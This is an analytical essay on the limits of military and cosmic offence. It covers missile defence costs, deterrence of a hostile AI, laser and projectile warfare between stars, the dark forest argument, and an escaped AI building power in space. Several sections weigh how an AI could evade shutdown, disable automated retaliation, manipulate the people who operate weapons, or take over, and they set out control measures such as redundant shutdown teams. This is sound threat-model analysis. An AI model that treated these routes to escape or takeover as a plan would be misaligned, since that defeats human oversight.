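Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025, would try to intercept missiles in all three phases. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that such a system would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, $743 billion of this would pay for 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which together could engage ten missiles at once. Each interceptor would last about five years,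 so the United States would have to launch roughly 30,000 over the 20 years. The administration puts the cost at $185 billion, but it has not published its full plans, and its figure seems to cover a shorter period.

On these numbers, the defender pays about $74 billion over 20 years for each missile it can engage at the same time. Even if AI cut that cost by a factor of ten, it would still be more than $7 billion, many times the price of another missile. Cheaper rockets would not help much, because launches account for less than 5% of the cost. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) call such a defence expensive yet brittle and think Russia and China could easily get around it. Defense One (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, told lawmakers that the boost-phase interceptors would not go into production unless they were affordable.

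This is strong evidence against a shield that could stop a full Russian attack. It is weaker evidence against Pimpale's argument, in which the interceptors face only the few missiles left after a first strike. A defence that could stop ten missiles might be enough if no submarine survived.

### What better software could change

Better software would help with every part of a disarming strike, but it would leave some obstacles in place:

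| Task | What better software could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Finding submarines | Pick out faint signals from many sensors | Seawater blocks radar, and someone has to build and place the sensors |
| Hitting missile trucks | Search images faster and narrow the area to attack | Trucks keep moving, and tunnels hide them |
| Cutting command links | Find more flaws in networks | Deep bunkers, and orders issued in advance |
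| Hitting missiles in the boost phase | Save seconds in tracking and deciding | Engines burn for minutes, and most satellites are out of range |
| Telling warheads from decoys | Compare small differences in movement and heat | Nothing to compare if the balloons look the same |

The American Physical Society accepts that machine learning might save some time in the boost phase, but nobody has worked out how much. The saving could not be large for the Hwasong-18, because an interceptor would have only 145 seconds to reach the missile even if the defender knew where to aim at the moment of launch.

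A vastly more capable attacker would probably gain most by attacking the command links, because that may depend more on finding flaws than on building things. Winter-Levy also considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence, and the hardest to assess. A state could protect itself by keeping its launch systems off other networks, but Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run those systems.

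### Could humans deter an AI?

Nuclear deterrence theory is about governments, and Fearon says he has no considered view on AIs that act for themselves. But deterrence could apply to any opponent that weighs consequences. In Lalwani's account, attackers can be deterred by uncertainty about whether an attack would work, as well as by the harm they would suffer.

Nuclear threats work on governments because governments want to keep their cities and stay in power. An AI might not care about either. It would probably care about its computers and electricity if it needed them to achieve its goals, and it might want to keep running for the same reason. But an AI with a short task might not mind what happened to it afterwards, and one with many copies might accept the loss of most of them. People would need to know what an AI wanted before they could be confident of deterring it.

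Nuclear weapons could destroy data centres, power stations and chip factories, but people need those too. Many are near cities or in countries that had no part in the AI's attack. Strikes would do people less harm if the AI had its own factories in remote places, but by then it might also be able to protect them.

The AI would have to believe that people would carry out the threat. Suppose its present position is worth 10 to it, a successful takeover is worth 100, and retaliation would leave it with nothing. If only retaliation could stop it, it should attack unless it thinks retaliation is at least 90% likely. If its present position were worth 50, a 50% chance of retaliation would be enough to deter it. Such a threat could not deter an AI that expected people to delete it anyway, so it works best with a believable promise to leave the AI alone if it behaves.

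It might be hard to convince an AI that retaliation was likely. After an attack, leaders might surrender rather than destroy the machines that kept their people alive, and a very capable AI might predict this. Leaders could make the threat more believable by automating it, as the Soviet Union did with Dead Hand. But then nobody could stop the retaliation if it began by mistake, and the AI might find a way to disable the system.

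Making an attack likely to fail avoids some of these problems, because nobody has to carry out a terrible threat afterwards. People could apply the idea of a second-strike force to their means of shutting an AI down. Suppose that any one of 100 independent teams could cut off the electricity or chips that an AI needed. An AI with a 99% chance of stopping each team would have only a 37% chance of stopping them all. The teams would need separate equipment and orders, since otherwise one flaw or forged message might stop every team. They would also need to be very unlikely to act on a false alarm. If each had a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did.

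## How far can an attack reach across space?

A nuclear missile can reach another continent in less than an hour. In space, an attack may take years or millions of years to arrive, which could give a defender much more time. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argues that distance gives a prepared defender a large advantage, even against an opponent with the energy of a whole galaxy. If so, distance might be another limit that no intelligence can overcome. But an AI might also move far away from the people trying to stop it.

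Millidge imagines a war between our galaxy and Andromeda, which is 2.5 million light-years away, so light takes 2.5 million years to travel between them. The two sides are about equally strong, use most of their stars' energy, and have developed every useful technology. Nothing travels faster than light. The attacker can use lasers, high-speed projectiles or invasion fleets.

### Lasers between galaxies

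A laser beam travels at the speed of light, so its target can't see it before it hits. In a 2026 video for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin says that stars across a galaxy might together deliver 10³⁵ watts to one target. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so a perfectly focused beam of that power would do it in about a thousandth of a second.

Even a perfect laser beam spreads out, however. The width of the spot it makes is roughly:

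2.44 × wavelength × distance / aperture

The aperture is the width of the mirror, or of an array of mirrors working as one. For visible light with a wavelength of half a micrometre, the formula gives:

| Width of the array | Spot at 42 light-years | Spot at 2.5 million light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 38 km | 12,800 km, about the width of the Earth | 760 million km |
| 5,000 km | 97 km | 5.8 million km |
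| 1 million km | 0.5 km | 29,000 km |
| 72 million km | 7 m | 400 km |

Hitting a 400 km spot in another galaxy takes an array about half as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. This is far wider than the thousands of kilometres Millidge suggests would be enough to hit targets a few hundred kilometres wide. An anonymous physics critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, points out Millidge's mistake but overcorrects, giving a width more than 1,000 times what the formula requires.

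This mistake would not save a planet. With a 5,000 km array, only about five millionths of the beam would hit the Earth, but if the attacker fired 10³⁵ watts from many such arrays, that fraction would still be enough to destroy it within minutes. Even the output of a single star like the Sun, spread over the same spot, would be about 10,000 times as bright as sunlight on Earth. Another objection in the critique is that an attacker could not synchronise lasers across a galaxy during a battle. This seems weak against a planned attack, because lasers around different stars could follow a timetable set long before, and their light waves would not have to match.

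A bigger problem for the attacker is old information. Light from the target takes 2.5 million years to reach the attacker, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to reach the target. Suppose a space habitat changes its speed by 1 km a second just after that light leaves it. If we ignore gravity, the habitat will be about 17 light-years from its expected position when the beam arrives. The attacker would need about three million billion spots, each 5.8 million km wide, to cover everywhere the habitat could be.

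Millidge therefore advises defenders to leave planets and stars, whose paths are easy to predict, and live in billions of habitats that change course at random. They could take hydrogen from the stars as fuel. Millidge says attacking the habitats would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". The main drawback is that a scattered civilisation thinks and communicates more slowly.

Millidge's defence relies mainly on moving unpredictably, which works even if the attacker can see where every habitat used to be. This weakens the critique's objection that scattered habitats would not be hidden because they give off as much waste heat as concentrated ones. The critique's objection to another of Millidge's ideas, hiding behind a black hole, is stronger, because a black hole's gravity can focus light on the region behind it.

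### Projectiles and warning time

A relativistic projectile, often called a relativistic kill vehicle, is an object launched at a large fraction of the speed of light that does damage solely through the energy of its motion. Korhonen (2013) calculates in *MAD with aliens?* that one tonne moving at 99% of the speed of light carries as much energy as 131 billion tonnes of TNT, about 20 times the world's nuclear arsenal.

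Unlike a laser beam, a projectile can look for its target and steer as it approaches. But it arrives after the light from its launch, so a defender who sees the launch gets some warning. If d is the distance, v is the projectile's speed and c is the speed of light, the warning time is:

d/v − d/c = (d/c)(c/v − 1)

| Launched from | At 50% of light speed | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nearest star, 4.2 light-years away | 4.2 years | 6 months | 16 days |
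| A star 42 light-years away | 42 years | 4.7 years | 5 months |
| Andromeda | 2.5 million years | 278,000 years | 25,000 years |

These times assume the defender notices the launch and recognises what it is. Korhonen estimates that a telescope like Hubble might detect a simple probe approaching at 12% of the speed of light only 12 to 24 hours before impact.

An attacker can shorten the warning by using a faster projectile, but this takes far more energy. Kurzgesagt's *Sources*, notes for an educational video on interstellar war, describes a 300 kg projectile that would arrive from 42 light-years away only 5.3 seconds behind its own light. The defender might get a few days' warning from the time the projectile spent speeding up. Launching it by rocket would take about 590,000 tonnes of fuel, even with an antimatter engine. Pushing it with lasers from home would avoid carrying the fuel, but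 the attacker would still have to supply the energy.

Defenders can make a projectile miss without destroying it, by melting part of its surface with a laser, which pushes it sideways. Launching a million-tonne projectile at 90% of the speed of light takes at least 1.2 × 10²⁶ joules. The critique estimates that giving it a sideways speed of 25 metres a second would take 10²⁰ joules. It objects that this is too much energy to call a nudge, but it is only about a millionth of the launch energy.

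The critique uses a sideways speed of 25 metres a second because a projectile deflected by that much would miss its target by 100 km after the 4,000 seconds it takes to cross one light-hour. However, if the defender first detected the projectile by light that left it at that distance, the light would take 3,600 seconds to arrive, leaving only 400 seconds before impact. A laser fired at once would hit the projectile about 210 seconds before impact.

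The projectile would then need a push 19 times as strong to miss a habitat by 100 km, and about 1,200 times as strong to miss the Earth. If the energy needed rises in proportion, launching the projectile takes about 60,000 times as much energy as protecting the habitat, and about 1,000 times as much as protecting the Earth. The defender still has the advantage, but it is much smaller for a planet, which is large and cannot move aside. Lasers stationed further out would give the defender more time.

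Beam spread is not a serious problem at such short range. A mirror 1 km wide could focus a laser to a spot about 70 metres across by the time the beam reached the projectile.

The attacker could split the projectile into 1,000 pieces, each with its own small engine. The pieces would weigh no more in total, so pushing them all aside would take about the same energy, but the defender would have to find and track 1,000 targets. An attacker might therefore do better by overwhelming the defender's sensors and lasers than by trying to use up its energy.

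*Colder Wars*, an essay on the website of the writer gwern, doubts that anyone could stop a very large projectile. If a bomb broke up a billion tonnes of ice heading for New York at half the speed of light, the same mass of ice would still be heading for the city. This is a problem for a last-moment defence, but pieces pushed sideways early enough would miss. The essay also suggests that a guided asteroid could carry lasers to defend itself, and would only have to survive until impact.

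### Invasion fleets

An invasion fleet has to slow down when it arrives. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), Millidge explains that lasers at home can push the ships on their way, but nobody at the other end will help them stop. If they brake with rockets, the mass of a ship with fuel, divided by its mass after braking, must be:

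exp((c/u) × artanh(v/c))

The fuel a ship needs to stop depends on the speed of its exhaust, u. A ship arriving at 90% of the speed of light needs about 7 tonnes of fuel for every tonne that stops if it has a very advanced antimatter rocket with exhaust at 69% of the speed of light. With exhaust at 10% of the speed of light, it needs about 2.5 million tonnes of fuel for every tonne that stops.

The attacker could use magnetic sails instead, which brake against the thin gas between the stars and need no fuel. But either method gives off energy that the defender can see, and Millidge thinks a large fleet might take thousands of years to stop. The fleet would then face a defender with all its factories nearby.

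Invaders would also have badly outdated information about their target. Kurzgesagt gives the example of a fleet that travels 42 light-years at a quarter of the speed of light and reaches Earth in 2023. It would have left in 1855, when the latest news from Earth was from 1813, so its commanders would have prepared to fight the armies of the Napoleonic Wars.

A small self-replicating probe might do better, because it could hide in a damaged part of the defenders' galaxy and build weapons there, so the attacker would no longer have to fire from millions of light-years away. The defenders would have to find every probe before it multiplied, much as people hunting a rogue AI would have to find every copy.

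### Why this does not protect the Earth

Millidge concludes that an attacker would usually use up more resources in a war between galaxies than it could gain. Wiblin infers that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. Even an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would make more by using its own galaxy than by invading its neighbour's.

This conclusion depends on the defenders being as strong as the attacker, well prepared and widely scattered, and on there being no major surprises in physics. The critique goes too far in calling the argument circular for assuming that the sides are equal, because equality does not guarantee that defence takes less energy than attack. But we can learn little from the calculation about conflicts between unequal sides.

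Humans have not scattered or prepared, and they live on a planet whose position an enemy could predict far in advance. Deflecting the million-tonne projectile away from the Earth would take about 200 times as much energy as humanity uses in a year, delivered within minutes. If the attacker collected just 1% of the output of a star somewhat dimmer than the Sun, as in Kurzgesagt's example, it could gather the launch energy in about two minutes, assuming no losses. It would have 50 billion times as much power as humanity, so a defensive advantage of 1,000 to one would not help much.

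A more capable attacker might also understand physics that humans do not, in which case these calculations could be wrong in ways nobody can estimate.

Distance protects a defender less between stars than between galaxies. Millidge thinks attack and defence are much more evenly balanced between stars, because the attacker's information is only years or centuries old. Over a round trip of 84 years, a habitat drifting at 1 km a second moves about 2.7 billion km, nearly the distance from the Sun to Uranus. That leaves the attacker a lot of space to search, but the distance moved is tiny compared with 17 light-years.

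Wiblin takes some comfort that nobody has destroyed the Earth in the past billion years, although its signs of life may have been visible from other galaxies. This is some evidence that no powerful and hostile civilisation is nearby, but it is weaker than it looks, because anyone whose planet had been destroyed would not be around to make this observation.

### The dark forest

The Chinese novelist Liu Cixin popularised a more frightening view in *The Dark Forest* (2008), that the safest policy for a civilisation is to hide and to destroy any stranger it finds. In the novel, every civilisation wants to survive and grow, but the universe has only so much matter. Mind Matters (2021) describes two further assumptions, "chains of suspicion" and "technological explosion". The first is that civilisations cannot tell whether a stranger is peaceful, or whether the stranger thinks they are, and messages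 take too long to settle the question. The second is that a weak civilisation may suddenly become much stronger. If every civilisation hides, that would explain why astronomers have found no sign of anyone else.

The argument combines the motives for pre-emptive and preventive strikes, since each side fears both an immediate attack and a stronger neighbour later. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, warn that first contact could lead to a war that neither side wanted, because they might be unable to communicate. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes an extreme case of technological explosion. Travellers moving towards Earth at very nearly the speed of light could see all 10,000 years of human civilisation pass in less than a year of their own time, which would give them good reason to hide or to strike early.

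In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, Naudé (2023) writes that any advanced civilisation we meet will probably be an AI, and uses the dark forest argument as one reason to consider such an AI a threat to human existence.

Korhonen doubts that striking strangers is a good way to stay safe. The attacker has to find everything that matters, hit it hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and avoid punishment by anyone else. If each has a 95% chance of going well, independently of the others, the chance that somebody strikes back is:

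1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%

With a 90% chance for each, it is 34%. Korhonen argues that nuclear powers have been deterred by the prospect of losing a tenth or less of what they have, so a risk of this size should make an attacker cautious.

The attacker would also be acting on old information. Even if the galaxy had a million evenly spread civilisations, they would be about 200 light-years apart, so an attack would arrive at least 400 years after the light that prompted it left the victim. The victim might have space colonies by then. If 5,000 people survived and their numbers grew by 1% a year, they would reach seven billion again in about 1,400 years. Korhonen estimates just over 700 years, which would need growth of about 2%. Both are short times for a civilisation trying to stay safe for millions of years.

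A civilisation that looks weak might also be a powerful one pretending to be young to find out which of its neighbours attack. Or, without any deception, it might be much stronger than it looks. The captain of a sixteenth-century warship who saw pleasure boats off a modern beach might wrongly conclude that he had nothing to fear.

These are good objections to striking without thinking, but the risk of retaliation has to be weighed against the risk of waiting. If a civilisation thought its neighbour had a 50% chance of destroying it later, it might accept an 18.5% chance of being punished. Korhonen's case is also weaker when the victim, like humanity today, lives on one planet and has no weapons that can reach another star. Korhonen replies that a civilisation that can never be a threat is not worth attacking, but humans might become a threat.

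*Colder Wars* objects that the victim might not know whom to punish. Investigators can trace a nuclear bomb by its radioactive material, but an attacker could use an asteroid from the victim's own solar system, or steal one from a third civilisation. The essay predicts that deterrence will fail and that first strikes are almost certain. But it underestimates the attacker's risk of being seen, because the attacker has to be sure that nobody anywhere noticed the ships that moved the asteroid.

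### Who else is watching?

Witnesses are central to *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026), by the computer scientist Harvey Dam. Dam examined 16 treatments of the decision to strike a stranger and found that ten assume everyone knows who the players are. In space, nobody can be sure of that. Dam applies the same question to networks of independent software agents, which may also be unable to tell who else is there.

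In Dam's model, a player has found one neighbour and can attack it, collaborate with it or do neither. The player wants to survive for as many time steps as possible. Suppose that striking is better by m steps if no unseen player does anything. Striking is then the better choice, whatever else the player believes, only if the chance that an unseen player acts is no more than:

m / (m + a(n − 1))

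Here *a* is the chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks, and *n* is the number of steps after the first. An unseen player might attack either side or help the player who is deciding.

In one example, the neighbour is certain to attack at every step after the first, with a 99% chance of success each time. A strike has a 90% chance of destroying it, a is 0.9, and n is 2. A player who strikes can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 of the three steps, against 1.91 for one who does nothing. So m is 0.72, and the threshold is:

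0.72 / (0.72 + 0.9) = 0.445

Even against a known aggressor, striking is the better choice whatever one believes about the unseen players only if the chance that one of them acts is below about 45%. Above that, doing nothing can be better, for example if unseen players would help a peaceful player but punish one that attacks. The threshold falls to 40% over six later steps and 4% over 200, because unseen players have more time to make a difference.

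Dam does not conclude that striking is usually wrong, because the same limit applies to arguments for peace, and unseen players can sometimes make a strike safer. In another example, a strike reveals the player to a weak attacker, which attacks first with a 10% chance of success. A much stronger attacker is then slightly less likely to find the player still there, and this is just enough to make another target more attractive. On average, the player is alive at the start of 4.87 of the seven steps if it strikes, and 1.97 if it does nothing.

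The thresholds apply when an unseen player could be close enough to respond by the next step. If a player knew that everyone else was far away, the threshold over six later steps would rise from 40% to as much as 77%. An AI deciding whether to attack people on Earth would struggle to rule out nearby witnesses, since other AIs might be running on the same network.

Other writers give reasons why civilisations might not attack strangers. Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, argue that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that there are many more, and that something keeps them from attacking one another. This seems plausible, but it leaves open what restrains them and whether it protects newcomers. Navarro and Pereau, in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, analyse the strategic problems in Liu's novels. According to Dam, they treat a strike as a task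 that everyone would rather leave to somebody else, because the attacker bears the burden while all the others share the benefit.

### An AI in space against people on Earth

An AI built on Earth could create a much nearer threat by expanding into space. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that friendly AIs may stay on Earth because the governments and companies controlling them have no interest in colonising space. A hostile AI that escaped could then use the resources left unused in space. It might build a giant laser or redirect a large asteroid, which defenders on Earth might be unable to stop. The post concludes that defenders must control enough resources to defeat any weapon someone could build from the rest.

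The argument is convincing over a long enough period. The Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a side confined to the planet would eventually have far less energy than one that could build anywhere around the Sun. Distance would give the Earth very little protection, because light crosses 300 million km, twice the distance from the Earth to the Sun, in about 17 minutes, and the Earth's path is easy to predict.

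The AI's machines would be harder to hit. If people fired a laser at a spacecraft 300 million km away, the beam would arrive about 33 minutes after the spacecraft gave off the light they used to aim. A spacecraft that changed its speed by 1 km a second could by then be 2,000 km from where they expected it to be. The AI could therefore use Millidge's method of defence, but people on Earth could not.

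Some targets in space cannot dodge, though. A reader of the post noted that a huge, thin structure for focusing a laser might collapse if a cheap projectile from Earth hit it. People could also shelter deep underground, and *Colder Wars* notes that a planet has oceans to absorb heat and plenty of material for armour. An asteroid travelling at 20 km a second would take almost six months to cover 300 million km, which might leave enough time to deflect it if the AI did not interfere.

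Experience near the Earth does not settle whether space favours the attacker. Although satellites follow predictable orbits and are easy to damage, Townsend (2020), in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, considers the attacker's advantage there a misperception and warns that believing in it fuels an arms race. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that groups of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance towards defence, because an attacker can no longer disable the system by hitting a few of them. Both discuss rivals that can replace lost satellites from factories on Earth, which an AI in space might be unable to do at first.

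The most important question is probably how quickly the AI could grow. A discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* cites an estimate that it would take about 36 years to surround the Sun with solar collectors made from the planet Mercury. The estimate leaves out the work of refining materials and building infrastructure, but it also allows five years to build each collector, and an advanced AI might build them faster.

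The AI could become dangerous long before it finished building its solar collectors. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, collectors that turned 20% of sunlight into electricity would need to cover about 67,000 km², roughly the area of Ireland, to match humanity's power use. Starting from one square kilometre, that takes 16 doublings. People would have 16 years to respond if the AI's factories doubled the area every year, but only 16 months if they doubled it every month.

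People have their best chance before the doubling starts. The AI would first have to launch equipment from Earth, then mine, build and repair everything without human help. Rockets are hard to hide, so governments could inspect what they carry and limit how much machinery an AI operates in space. That would be much easier than fighting an AI that already had its own factories there.

Sending friendly AIs into space first would be riskier than the LessWrong post suggests. The AIs would need factories that could grow without supplies from Earth, and people could not easily switch off the factories if the AIs turned out to be disloyal. If no hostile AI had reached space, the defenders might create the threat they were trying to prevent.
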